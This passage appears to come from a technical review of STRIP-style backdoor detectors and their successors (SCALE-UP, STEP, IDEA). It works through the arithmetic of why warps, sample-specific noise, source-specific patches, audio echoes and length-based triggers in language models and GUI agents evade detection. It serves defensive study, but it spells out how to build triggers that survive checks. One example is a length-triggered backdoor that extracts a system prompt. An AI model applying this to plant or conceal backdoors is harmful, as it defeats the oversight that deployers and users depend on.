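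Blending also makes the rest of the picture fainter. Averaging two unrelated images of equal contrast leaves about 71% of that contrast, because their light and dark areas partly cancel out. Averaging halves the pattern's own contrast, so the pattern loses only about 30% of its strength relative to its surroundings.

The equation is slightly different for the Hello Kitty picture because laying it over a photograph also dims the photograph. If k is the picture and α the blend ratio, each copy contains aαk. With α = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the picture makes up 15% of every copy and contributes up to 38 of the 255 brightness levels.

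A pattern that survives blending may still be too weak to activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues' noise pattern, for example, worked far less often at half strength. The Hello Kitty pattern evidently remained much more effective, since the model's predictions stayed almost certain.

SIG's stripes, FTrojan's frequency patterns and a constant shift of the red, green and blue values all follow the first equation. Refool does too. Its reflection varies from image to image, but STRIP makes all its copies from one input, so they all contain the same reflection. Gao and colleagues tested a simple case of such variation by planting ten different triggers with the same target class, and STRIP separated clean and triggered inputs perfectly for each trigger.

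A warp behaves differently. If W is the warp, STRIP's copy is aW(x) + bz. If the attacker warped the blended image instead, the result would be

W(ax + bz) = aW(x) + bW(z)

This works because each pixel of a warped image is a weighted average of pixels in the original, and the weights depend only on the warp. STRIP's copy differs from the properly warped blend by

b(z − W(z))

In other words, the content from the input has the warp and the content from the clean image does not.

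The table shows a row of five pixels, with both weights at 0.5. This simple warp replaces each pixel except the last with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. The table's final row instead uses stripes, which alternately add and subtract 20.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input without a trigger, x | 40 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Warped input, W(x) | 40 | 120 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
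| Clean image, z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Warped clean image, W(z) | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Blend of x and z | 70 | 70 | 150 | 110 | 110 |
| STRIP's copy of the warped input | 70 | 110 | 150 | 110 | 110 |
| Properly warped blend | 70 | 110 | 130 | 110 | 110 |
| STRIP's copy of the striped input | 80 | 60 | 160 | 100 | 120 |

The copy of the warped input matches the properly warped blend at pixel 2, where x has an edge, but at pixel 3, where z has an edge, its value is 150 instead of 130. The difference of 20 is half of 100 − 60, as the formula predicts. Another clean image would have its edges elsewhere, so the mismatch moves from copy to copy. The stripes, by contrast, change the blend by +10, −10, +10, −10 and +10 whatever the clean image is.

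However, blending does not erase the warp. It raised pixel 2 of the input by 80, and the same pixel is 40 higher in the copy than in the blend of x and z. That would be true with any clean image, because

aW(x) + bz = (ax + bz) + a(W(x) − x)

This has the same form as the equation for an additive trigger, so we can't determine from the arithmetic alone whether a warp will escape STRIP. A model that responds to small traces of warping might still respond to every blended copy, whereas one that needs the whole image to follow a single smooth warp would not, because half of the content doesn't follow it. Nguyen and Tran trained their networks to ignore rough versions of the warp, which probably makes them more like the second kind. This is only an inference, because a half-warped blend differs from a roughly warped image.

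With a sample-specific trigger, the pattern d(x) depends on the image. STRIP's copy is

(ax + bz) + a·d(x)

while the attacker's encoder would have given the blended image a different pattern, d(ax + bz). If the model needs the pattern to match the picture, blending weakens the trigger in two ways, since the pattern becomes fainter and the picture changes underneath it. Some of the match may remain, because the copy still contains half of x.

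*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* reports that when the attackers' encoder added triggers to images of pure random noise, these images activated the backdoor at least 99.9% of the time. The backdoor therefore works even on very strange images, as long as the encoder has computed the pattern for them. If blending does disable this trigger, the likely reason is that the pattern becomes weaker or no longer matches the image, not that two overlaid photographs look odd.

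This derivation still needs testing, which would be quite easy for an experimenter who knows the trigger. For WaNet, the experimenter would make two versions of each copy, one by warping the input before blending it with a clean image and one by warping after blending. If the model confidently chose the target class only for the second version, the unwarped content would be the cause of the failure on the first. If it did so for neither, the backdoor doesn't work on mixed images at all. The same comparison would work with the encoder.

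### Tests by the attacks' designers

Nguyen and Tran's WaNet paper gives the same explanation as the derivation, that STRIP's blending will "modify the image content and break the backdoor warping". Their evidence is a set of histograms in which the entropies of clean and triggered inputs cover similar ranges. The paper doesn't report a false acceptance rate or an AUROC.

The histograms also can't show whether the warp or the special training was responsible. Nguyen and Tran compared models trained with and without the rough warps, but they used Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, which flagged the models trained without rough warps but not the others. The derivation suggests that STRIP might show a similar difference, since small traces of warping survive in the blend.

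*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* reports that its trigger gives a higher entropy than the two corner squares in its heatmap comparison, so the effects of size and variation are again hard to separate. Higher entropy makes detection harder, but detection can still succeed, depending on where the clean scores lie.

The paper's two sets of images could be used to test this explanation. Noise computed for one face nearly always worked on other faces, unlike the noise for ImageNet pictures. If STRIP fails because the pattern no longer matches the picture, it should do considerably better on the faces than on the ImageNet pictures.

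Sarkar and colleagues give actual detection rates for their facial triggers, at an FRR of 1%.

| Trigger | Detected by STRIP |
|---|---|
| Four photo filters | 0% |
| Natural smile | 0% |
| Raised eyebrows | 20% |
| Narrowed eyes | 20% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% |

They attribute these results to the triggers being large and "heavily dynamic", meaning that the triggers change from face to face. Size is a poor explanation because of the Hello Kitty result and because an expression changes only part of the face.

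The filters could also have defeated STRIP because each backdoor worked only on pictures of one person. Blending adds a second person's face, which might stop such a backdoor from working even if the trigger were a sticker.

The facial expressions are more informative because they worked as triggers on anyone, but each was tested on only ten triggered images, so a detection rate of 30% means three images. For the natural smile, nine of the ten images fooled the model and STRIP flagged none of the ten, which is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 26%. For narrowed eyes, four of the ten images did not fool the model, so some of the images STRIP missed were harmless.

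Even with so few images, the smile is a useful case because it is a local trigger but changes the content of the picture, as a warp does. Sarkar and colleagues describe training on expressionless faces and reserving expressions for triggered images. If STRIP's clean images were also expressionless, each blended copy would have shown a smiling mouth and a neutral one on top of each other.

### Independent tests disagree about warps

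Researchers who propose an attack have an interest in reporting that detectors fail. Three papers that propose other detectors have also run STRIP, although researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method carefully. *SCALE-UP* (2023) and *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on new inputs, while *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) used it to search a training set for poisoned images. The table gives STRIP's AUROC in per cent. In each pair, the first figure is for CIFAR-10 and the second is for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, or for German traffic signs in the *TED++* results.

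| Trigger | *SCALE-UP* | Le and colleagues | *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 98.9 / 95.9 | 64.1 / 95.3 | 99.96 / 99.7 |
| Blended picture | – | 73.9 / 91.5 | 99.6 / 99.9 |
| Universal adversarial pattern | 67.1 / 63.8 | – | 98.6 / – |
| WaNet | 47.5 / 50.1 | 45.6 / 45.6 | 89.6 / 99.6 |
| Sample-specific noise | 49.8 / 47.1 | – | – |

The clearest contrast is in *SCALE-UP*, where STRIP detected most of the patches but did no better than guessing on the warp (WaNet) and the sample-specific noise, although every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. The paper suggests that STRIP and other older detectors assume the trigger is "sample-agnostic or static". That fits the failure on the noise but explains the failure on WaNet less convincingly, because WaNet applies the same warp to every image.

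In the attack of Chen and colleagues, the blended picture normally covers the whole image. STRIP detected it better than the patch in two cases. On CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of 73.9% for the picture and 64.1% for the patch. On 200 ImageNet classes, *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* reports 99.2% for the picture and 86.8% for the patch. This may be because a small white square can almost disappear when STRIP blends it with a bright part of a clean image, while many pixels of a large picture remain visible.

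The 73.9% is therefore weak evidence that covering the whole image helps a trigger escape. The same experiment produced an even lower figure for a simple patch, which *SCALE-UP* detected with an AUROC of 98.9% on the same kind of images. Differences in the patch, the training or the blending weights could all have contributed. (Fixed additions are also easy to detect in sound, where *STEP* (2026) reports AUROCs above 99.9% for STRIP on two of them.)

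The universal adversarial pattern is harder for the derivation to explain. It is a fixed addition, so it should survive blending at reduced strength. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* detected it easily, but *SCALE-UP* reports an AUROC of only 67.1% for it. The equation shows how much of a pattern remains after blending, but whether that is enough to activate the backdoor depends on the model.

The papers disagree most about WaNet. Two report that STRIP performs at chance level against it, while the third reports an AUROC of 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.6% on Tiny ImageNet. Architecture is unlikely to explain the difference, because *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* and Le and colleagues both used ResNet-18.

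The blending weights could matter more. In the row of pixels above, lowering the clean image's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the mismatch at pixel 3 from 20 to 4, so a warp would be more likely to survive. But clean inputs would also keep more of their own content, so their entropy would fall and could still overlap with that of triggered inputs. Weights alone also can't explain why STRIP performed so differently on patches and warps in the *SCALE-UP* experiments, unless the weights changed between attacks.

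How the models were trained may be the best explanation. Le and colleagues class WaNet as an attack in which the attacker controls the training, and they say such attacks typically include special "noise modes". *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* assumes that attackers who know about its detector cannot manipulate the training. If its WaNet models never saw rough warps, they may have learned the small traces of warping that survive blending. This is a guess, though, because an attacker who supplies only data could still include roughly warped images.

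*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* also trained its models without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly shifting, flipping or otherwise varying the training images. Nguyen and Tran used random crops and rotations. Without such variation, a network trains on the same version of each image every time and may depend more on exact pixel values.

Finally, *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* scored images that the network had seen during training. Each blended copy contained half of a warped image that the network had learned to assign to the target class, which could keep the network's prediction confident even if the warp no longer worked. But the network had also seen the clean training images, so their entropy might have been lower too, which makes the effect on the AUROC unclear.

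A second disagreement may have a similar cause. Adaptive-Blend is a version of the blended-picture attack designed to keep clean and triggered images close together in the network's internal features. Le and colleagues reported an AUROC of 91.0% for STRIP against it on CIFAR-10, while *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* reports 13.8%. An AUROC that low means the triggered images usually had higher entropy than the clean ones, so flagging high scores instead of low ones would have given an AUROC of 86.2%. BackdoorBench's version of STRIP, which flags scores at both extremes, might therefore have caught some of the triggered images.

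*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* also tested DFST, which uses a neural network to change the style of the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 76.8% for DFST and 89.6% for WaNet. This suggests that transformation triggers were harder for STRIP to detect on these images, even in the experiments where it did best. On Tiny ImageNet, however, WaNet's warp was no harder to detect than the patch.

### Ordinary patches that escape

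STRIP can also have trouble with small patches, so size doesn't seem to be its main problem. Gao and colleagues tested such a case using trigger b, which STRIP had previously detected every time. This time they made the trigger source-specific, meaning that it worked only on images from chosen classes. It made the model classify seven kinds of CIFAR-10 images, including airplanes, cats and frogs, as "horse", with an average success rate of 98.20%. On ships and trucks, it succeeded only 19.7% and 12.4% of the time.

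Clean and triggered inputs still had different entropy distributions, and inputs with extremely low entropy were more likely to contain the trigger. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP could detect the attack if the defender had examples of triggered images, which defenders normally don't have.

In this case, blending changes the rest of the image but leaves the pattern as strong as it would be with any other patch. If the clean images come equally from all ten classes, a fifth of the copies contain a ship or a truck. Suppose those copies have an entropy of about 1 bit, the average for blended clean inputs in the earlier test of trigger b, and all the others have an entropy of zero. The input's score is then about 0.2 bits, close to the threshold Gao and colleagues used for an FRR of 0.5% in that test.

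A narrower condition should make detection harder. If the trigger worked on only one class in ten, about nine tenths of the copies would contain something from a class it doesn't work on. In the worst case for the defender, the score would be about 0.9 bits, much like a clean input's.

Le and colleagues tested four attacks that help separate the effect of this condition from the effect of varying the pattern. One uses an ordinary patch, and IAD computes a visible pattern for each image. TaCT, the attack from *Demon in the Variant*, works only on chosen classes. SSDT combines per-image patterns with this restriction to chosen classes. The last two columns give STRIP's AUROC.

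| Attack | Pattern varies with the image | Works on | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | No | Any class | 64.1% | 95.3% |
| IAD | Yes | Any class | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| TaCT | No | Chosen classes | 46.0% | 42.5% |
| SSDT | Yes | Chosen classes | 49.2% | 51.1% |

STRIP detected IAD almost perfectly but could not detect either source-specific attack. The IAD result contradicts the argument in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* that STRIP works only when all images carry the same trigger. For STRIP to detect an attack, the trigger has to keep working when another image is blended into the input, but it can differ completely from one input to the next.

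IAD is also a reason not to read too much into the derivation. It is the scattered trigger that SentiNet missed every time, and each of its patterns generally works only on the image it was made for, so we might expect blending to break it. Perhaps it survives because half of the original image is enough for the pattern to keep matching, or because the pattern is strong enough that a partial match is sufficient. Le and colleagues describe IAD's trigger as conspicuous. The sample-specific noise that STRIP missed is much fainter. The published image-quality figures for this noise imply a typical change of about 11 brightness levels out of 255 on ImageNet, and an equal blend would halve that.

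Nguyen and Tran tested another attack whose result depends on the original class. The model assigns a warped image to the next class in the list, so an image from class 3 is classified as class 4. They report that these models also pass STRIP. This adds little to the evidence about warping, because a sticker that followed the same rule would also give different results as the content of the blended copies changed.

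An attacker can also weaken STRIP through training. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) shows that training can make even a local trigger stop working when it is changed slightly.

### Tolerance as the deciding property

The earlier table compared triggers by extent, kind of change, variation between images and tolerance. Extent is a poor predictor of STRIP's failures, because STRIP caught the full-frame cartoon trigger and missed small source-specific patches. Variation between images is only slightly better, because STRIP caught IAD, whose pattern differs in every image, and usually missed WaNet, whose warp is always the same.

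The kind of change a trigger makes is a more useful guide to whether it survives blending. Blending weakens an added pattern but otherwise leaves it intact, whereas it mixes a warp or a smile with content that lacks it. But sample-specific noise is also an addition, and STRIP did no better than guessing on it. The warp, in turn, was detectable in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*.

Whether a trigger tolerates blending best predicts whether detection will fail. To tolerate blending, a trigger must keep the model very confident in the target class even when the trigger is weakened and part of the image comes from another picture, often of another class. A source-specific trigger may tolerate being weakened but not being mixed with another picture. WaNet's trigger survived rephotographing but did not tolerate blending.

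This prediction is partly circular because STRIP itself tests whether a trigger tolerates blending. To avoid the circularity, researchers would have to measure tolerance separately. For example, they could test the trigger at reduced strength on unblended images and at full strength on images that are already blended, then compare both results with STRIP's detection rate.

They would also have to repeat the measurements for every model. The results for WaNet range from 45.6% to 99.6%, so knowing that an attacker used a warp is not enough to tell whether STRIP will catch it.

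## The same tests on sound, text, screens and control systems

The blending equations apply to any numerical inputs that a defender can add together, including sound recordings. If they explain STRIP's results on images, STRIP should also detect a sound that an attacker adds to a recording, and have more trouble detecting a trigger that alters the existing sound. Text needs a different disturbance because a defender can't average two sentences.

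### Mixing sounds and replacing words

STRIP-ViTA, by Gao and colleagues, extends STRIP to text and sound. It differs from the original test only in how it perturbs each copy of the input.

A defender can mix two sound recordings much as STRIP mixes two pictures. In the notation of *STEP*, a 2026 study of audio backdoors, each copy of a recording x becomes

αx + (1 − α)z

where z is a random clean recording and α is the share of the original.

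For text, the defender replaces a fraction of the words in each copy. In Gao and colleagues' example, the trigger is one word at a particular position. Replacing other words leaves the trigger in place, whereas inserting words could move it.

Blending weakens an image trigger in every copy, but word replacement removes a trigger word from some copies and leaves it intact in the rest. Suppose the defender replaces half the words at random, and predictions have zero entropy when the trigger word remains and average 1 bit when it is replaced. The word remains in about half the copies, so the score is about 0.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for a clean text. If the backdoor needs three separate words, all three remain in only about one copy in eight, and the score rises to about 0.88 bits. Spreading a trigger over several words can therefore make it harder to detect with this test.

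Gao and colleagues tested STRIP-ViTA on images, film reviews, consumer complaints and one-second voice commands. At a false rejection rate of 3%, the average false acceptance rate was 1.1% for text and 3.55% for sound. They focused on input-agnostic triggers.

### Added sounds and altered voices

*STEP* includes harder cases. It tested seven triggers on a network that recognises 251 speakers from recordings of people reading aloud. Every attack succeeded at least 95.8% of the time. The table gives AUROCs, except for the column with STRIP's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where FRR equals FAR. The last column is for the study's own detector, also called STEP.

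| Trigger | Change to the recording | STRIP | STRIP's equal error rate | NEO | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | Adds a fixed tone | 99.97% | 0.77% | 48.91% | 99.97% |
| Ultrasonic | Adds an inaudible high tone | 99.97% | 0.52% | 47.27% | 100% |
| Natural | Adds an environmental sound | 100% | 0.12% | 50.14% | 99.85% |
| PBSM | Raises the pitch and masks the change | 91.61% | 14.51% | 49.82% | 97.34% |
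| JingleBack | Changes the style of the sound | 88.42% | 18.97% | 50.17% | 94.96% |
| EmoBack | Changes the emotion in the voice | 76.56% | 29.67% | 50.16% | 97.65% |
| TrojanRoom | Adds the echo of a particular room | 76.23% | 30.19% | 50.44% | 95.67% |

STRIP detected the three added sounds almost perfectly and did worse on all four changes to the speech, as the image results would suggest.

The room echo shows why. An echo is a convolution, so each moment of the new recording is a weighted sum of the sound at that moment and earlier ones. If E is the effect of the room, STRIP's copy is αE(x) + (1 − α)z. Playing both voices in the attacker's room would have given αE(x) + (1 − α)E(z). As with WaNet's warp, the content the defender adds lacks the trigger.

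STRIP still did much better than guessing on the echo, so one voice with the right echo must sometimes be enough to activate the backdoor. JingleBack also works by convolution, so the same equation applies to it, yet STRIP's AUROC is 12 percentage points higher on JingleBack than on the echo. The equation helps predict which triggers will be harder to detect, but not how much harder.

An AUROC of 76% would be little use in practice, because at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, STRIP rejects about 30% of clean recordings and misses about 30% of attacks.

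NEO, which covers small parts of an input and checks whether the label changes, did no better than guessing on any trigger. The version in this study covered ten random segments, each a tenth of a second long, with noise. *STEP* attributes the failure to triggers that alter the whole recording, since covering one segment cannot remove an echo or an emotion. But NEO also failed on the added sounds. Ten segments cover at most one second, so the test may have left most of those triggers in place too. A search over time also would not isolate a tone that plays throughout a recording, because the tone is local in frequency but not in time.

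### Predictions that are too stable or too fragile

The STEP detector combines a mixing test with its opposite. A speech model should still recognise a speaker when there is a little background noise, but a room-echo trigger may stop working when the acoustics change. STEP therefore treats a label as suspicious if it survives heavy mixing or if it changes under mild distortion. The procedure has four steps:

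1. Mix the recording with clean ones at three strengths, five times each. For each strength, record the share of copies whose label differs from the original label.
2. Apply eleven mild distortions, such as noise, a different echo, a low-pass filter or a change of speed, and record which ones change the label.
3. Score how unusual each set of results is, using a model that has learned only how clean recordings behave.
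4. Rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1, take a weighted average and flag the recording if it exceeds a threshold.

The more consistent score gets more weight. Each weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of that score on clean recordings. If the variance is 0.01 for mixing and 0.04 for distortion, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

STEP doesn't need class probabilities, which many online services don't provide. It also directly measures whether the label stays the same, which STRIP's entropy score doesn't.

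Its average AUROC was 97.92%, compared with 90.39% for STRIP. *STEP* also reports how each half of the detector performed alone.

| Trigger | Mixing only | Distortion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | 99.84% | 89.52% | 99.97% |
| EmoBack | 56.61% | 94.37% | 97.65% |
| TrojanRoom | 58.13% | 94.04% | 95.67% |

The mixing half did worse than STRIP on the last two triggers, possibly because a weakened trigger can still affect the class probabilities when it no longer determines the label. The two tests also used different numbers and strengths of mixtures, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

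Some of the distortions add or remove room echo, which may have helped against TrojanRoom. None targets emotion specifically, although changing the speed also alters pitch and rhythm.

STEP also worked on other networks, with an AUROC of 98.32% on a second speaker-recognition network, and 92.6% and 91.5% on two voice-command networks. The researchers also played audio with three of the triggers through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded it on three phones. STEP detected every recording on which the attack still worked. It needs 26 extra predictions per input, which a processor can run as a batch.

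According to the study, a trigger could not easily evade both tests, because one that withstands distortion would have to be present throughout the signal and would then probably withstand mixing too. Source-specific triggers may be an exception, since a trigger that works only for certain speakers might withstand noise and filtering but fail once the defender mixes in someone else's voice.

### When the trigger is the length of the text

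*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in language models that needs no trigger word. The trigger is the length of the input, counted in tokens (words and parts of words). A language model has to track the order of its tokens, and the signals it uses for this also carry information about length. The backdoor can respond to every text above a certain length, to a range of lengths or to one exact length. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it.

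Suppose a backdoor activates when a text has 200 tokens or more. A search for the most influential words would find no trigger word to remove, because the trigger is the text's length. The result of the entropy test depends on how the defender disturbs the text. Suppose the model is very confident when the backdoor is active and uncertain about disturbed texts when it is not. If the defender replaces words without changing the number of tokens, the test gives the right answer at every length. If the defender adds 80 tokens of clean text, a harmless text of 150 tokens grows to 230 and activates the backdoor, so the test wrongly flags it.

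The table compares this backdoor with one that activates only between 200 and 250 tokens.

| Original length | Replace words, either backdoor | Add 80 tokens, backdoor at 200 or more | Add 80 tokens, backdoor at 200 to 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 150 | Passes | False alarm | False alarm |
| 190 | Passes | False alarm | Passes |
| 220 (trigger present) | Detected | Detected | Missed |

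In the missed case, the added text lengthens the input from 220 to 300 tokens, which switches the backdoor off. If a backdoor responds only to one exact length, even replacing a word can switch it off, because the new word may have more tokens than the old one.

A false alarm on the 150-token text would still indicate a real backdoor, because the model classifies the original text correctly but assigns every longer copy to the target class. STRIP's score leaves out the original prediction, so it would not reveal this pattern. A defender could notice it by comparing the labels, as STEP does for sound.

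Added text can also make the threshold too low. It makes clean texts of 120 to 199 tokens long enough to activate the 200-token backdoor, so they all score near zero. If these texts make up more than 1% of the defender's clean set, a threshold set at the 1st percentile of clean scores will also be near zero and may miss real attacks.

The defender's clean set may contain the trigger, since ordinary texts can be long. Wen and colleagues show that a normal conversation can activate the backdoor by growing past the length threshold, without any action by the attacker.

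They also used the backdoor to make a model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it in advance. Such an answer is free text rather than a choice from a fixed list of classes, so a defender using entropy would first have to decide which probabilities to measure.

### Agents that operate a screen

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, adapted STRIP to agents that receive a screenshot and an instruction and respond with an action, such as a click at particular coordinates. They blended each screenshot equally with ten clean ones, left the instruction unchanged and measured the entropy over nine types of action. They set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%.

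| Trigger | Where it appears | Effect on the agent | Detected by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Icon in the bottom-right corner | Clicks a fixed point | 93.7% |
| Popup | Banner | Clicks the banner | 3.1% |
| TypeText | Same icon as Patch | Types the attacker's text | 0% |
| Grounding | Icon at a random position | Clicks the icon | 16.9% |
| Adaptive-Blend | Faint icons over the whole screen | Clicks the attacker's target | 5.8% |

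Adaptive-Blend is the only non-local trigger of the five. STRIP performed just as badly on two of the four local triggers, so trigger size can't be the main explanation. Patch and TypeText use the same icon, yet STRIP detected nearly all of one and none of the other. That difference must come from the action the attacker chose or from how each model learned the backdoor.

The way Kou and colleagues measured entropy may be part of the problem. If a user asks the agent to press a button, the instruction alone is enough for the agent to choose a click, even when the screenshot is hard to read. The entropy over action types could then stay low for clean inputs, as it did for STRIP on handwritten digits. The measure also ignores where the agent clicks, which several of these attacks change. Neither point explains why STRIP did so well on Patch.

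For Grounding, STRIP had an AUROC of 86.8% but caught only 16.9% of triggered inputs at the strict threshold. For Adaptive-Blend, the AUROC was 68.6%. The Adaptive-Blend overlay is also fainter than the Hello Kitty picture that STRIP detected in photographs. Its opacity is 15%, so it makes up 7.5% of an equal blend, while the Hello Kitty picture makes up 15%.

Kou and colleagues propose a detector, also called IDEA, that tests what controls the agent's action. It replaces the instruction with up to four others, each asking the agent to click a different screen element, and measures how much the agent's internal state changes. It also blurs up to four regions of the screenshot, one at a time, and records the largest change. A trigger can make the agent respond too little to a new instruction or too much to the blurring of one region.

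Unusual but harmless screens can also produce large movements. IDEA therefore compares each measurement with those for clean inputs whose internal states are equally far from the average. Let u be the amount by which the effect of a region exceeds the expected value, and v the amount by which the effect of the instructions falls short of it, both in standard deviations. The score is

√(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

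If u is 3 and v is −4, the score is 3. Adding the two values would give −1, so the agent's normal response to instructions would hide the unusual region.

At a target false alarm rate of 1%, IDEA detected 89.8% of successful attacks that used the Adaptive-Blend trigger and at least 96.2% with each of the other triggers. The comparison with STRIP is not exact, because STRIP's figures also count the few triggered inputs on which the attack failed. Unlike STRIP, IDEA also needs the model's weights.

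The Adaptive-Blend result shows that a region test can respond to a trigger without locating it. The region IDEA selected overlapped very little with the full-screen trigger, but removing that region had an unusually large effect on 99.6% of the successful attacks. SentiNet would also need the region to control the prediction on other images.

A simpler measure, the distance between the agent's internal state and the average clean state, did almost as well on this trigger, detecting 89.1% of the attacks. Kou and colleagues chose IDEA's formula after seeing results for these five triggers, so they also tested it on a new full-screen pattern. IDEA detected 97.5% of those attacks, and the distance alone detected 99.8%.

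### World models and their controllers

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) tested STRIP on world models, which predict how an action will change a situation. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state. A planner uses the model to compare many sequences of actions and carries out the best one. In a backdoored world model, the trigger moves the latent state to a point where the attacker's chosen action appears best to the planner, which has no backdoor itself.

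These actions are lists of continuous numbers, such as the movements of a robot arm's joints, so there are no class probabilities to compute entropy from. Riaño and colleagues instead blend the camera image equally with each of eight clean images, run the planner on each blend and compare the first actions. The score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of actions, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the actions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. A high average is suspicious. Unlike STRIP's original score, this one measures agreement between the blends.

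They also applied the same test to the encoder's output. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trigger | Test on the planner's actions | Test on the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% |
| Added noise | 72% | 100% |

The noise is an additive trigger, so from the image results we might expect an AUROC well above 72%. Riaño and colleagues attribute the lower figure to blending, which they say washes out the trigger by the time the planner chooses an action. But the blended images still contain the trigger. The study's noise triggers change pixels by at most 32 brightness levels out of 255, so an equal blend leaves a change of up to 16, which was enough to make the encoder's outputs unusually similar.

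Much of the agreement is therefore lost between the encoder and the final action. The blended images may produce latent states that are close to the attacker's chosen point, but not close enough for the planner to choose the same action every time. The planner also tries random sequences of actions, which could add variation. Using the same random sequences for every blend would help separate these two causes.

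Whether a trigger tolerates blending can therefore depend on where in a multi-stage system the defender measures the response. Measuring at the encoder takes much less computation, because the test on actions needs a full round of planning for every blend. Riaño and colleagues consider the action test too slow for real-time control.

The perfect result at the encoder depends on the attack sending every triggered image to the same latent state. When Riaño and colleagues trained a version of the attack whose trigger no longer worked on blended images, the AUROC at the encoder fell from 100% to 49%, but the attack still took control in 96% of triggered episodes.

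A reliable alarm alone would not make the controller safe, because the controller must choose an action at every step. It could compare the model's prediction with the next camera image, but only after carrying out the first affected action.

### Triggers in the timing of events

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) studied a trigger that covers a whole recording but does not show in a still picture of it. They used recordings from event cameras, in which each pixel reports when it becomes brighter or darker. The trigger changes the times of these events but not their number, location or direction of brightness change. The researchers divided each recording into 16 time steps and tested three kinds of change. On one network for handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when they gathered all the events into a single step, 69% when they moved them towards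 the start, and 22% when they shifted them all by the same interval.

Some detectors first add up the events at each pixel over time. If R is the resulting picture, E the recording and φ the change of timing, then

R(φ(E)) = R(E)

The picture is identical with and without the trigger. If STRIP works only from this picture, its scores for the two versions have the same distribution, and its AUROC is 50% whatever the blending weights or the number of copies. A heatmap of the picture can't distinguish the two versions either. Riaño and colleagues call defences that discard the timing "blind by construction".

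A defender who keeps the timing can blend two recordings one step at a time. Suppose each has 1,600 events, 100 in each of 16 steps, and the trigger moves all of one recording's events into step 8. An equal blend then has 850 events in step 8 and 50 in each other step. The peak is about half as high as in the triggered recording, but it appears at the same step in every blended copy, much as an added pattern would.

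Shifting the timing of events is more like WaNet's warp. When STRIP blends a shifted recording with a clean one, only half the events in the blend have the new timing. STRIP should therefore have more difficulty detecting a shift than a single burst, unless the network also responds to partly shifted recordings.

Riaño and colleagues also propose a detector that needs neither blending nor the network. It counts the events in each time step, and they report that it detects the timing changes they tested. The burst is the easiest to recognise this way because all 1,600 events fall in one of the 16 steps.

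## Detectors that change the disturbance or look inside the network

Blending can break a trigger because it adds content from a second, clean image. Several later detectors keep STRIP's idea that a backdoor makes predictions unusually stable, but they disturb the input or the network itself without adding another image. Other detectors disturb neither and compare the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on clean images.

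### Brightening the image

SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values of the input:

1. Run the model on the input and record the label.
2. Make five copies, with all pixel values multiplied by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Reduce any value above the maximum brightness to that maximum.
3. Run the model on the copies.
4. Compute the share of copies that keep the original label, and flag the input if this share exceeds a threshold.

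The defender needs only the model's predicted labels, and the simplest version requires no clean images. A second version uses clean images from each class to correct for classes whose images tend to keep their label when brightened.

A warp can survive this treatment. Because a warp W only averages pixels, multiplying an image by n before the warp gives the same result as multiplying it afterwards:

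W(nx) = nW(x)

Brightening a warped image gives exactly the same result as warping a brightened original, so the trigger remains throughout the image. An additive pattern also survives, because multiplying an image x and its added pattern d by n scales both equally: n(x + d) = nx + nd.

Both equations assume that pixel values can be multiplied without exceeding the maximum of 255. When SCALE-UP multiplies by 3, every value of 85 or more becomes 255, and when it multiplies by 11, every value of 24 or more does. Multiplying by 3 turns an edge between pixels of 10 and 50 into one between 30 and 150, but an edge between 100 and 200 disappears because both pixels become 255, and any trace of a warp there is lost. Hou and colleagues describe two more effects of this limit. A white square can vanish because its surroundings turn white too, and a clean image made up of pure black and white pixels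 doesn't change at all, so it keeps its label and looks suspicious.

*SCALE-UP* reports an AUROC of 91.8% against WaNet on CIFAR-10 and 94.3% on Tiny ImageNet, in the same experiments in which STRIP did no better than guessing. For sample-specific noise, the figures are 94.5% and 94.8%. Later tests of SCALE-UP against WaNet gave much lower scores. Hou and colleagues measured 67.2% on CIFAR-10, while Le and colleagues measured 72.5% on CIFAR-10 and 30.1% on German traffic signs. The loss of edges in bright areas could partly explain the low scores, since a warp mainly changes pixels at edges. If so, SCALE-UP should detect warps better in dark pictures than in light ones. But brightness can't explain why the CIFAR-10 scores differ between papers, because they used the same photographs.

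*SCALE-UP* also proves, for a simplified model called kernel regression, that triggered images keep the target label at any multiplier once there are nearly as many poisoned training examples as clean ones. Most attacks poison a much smaller share of the data, and the proof covers only patches and overlaid pictures, not warps.

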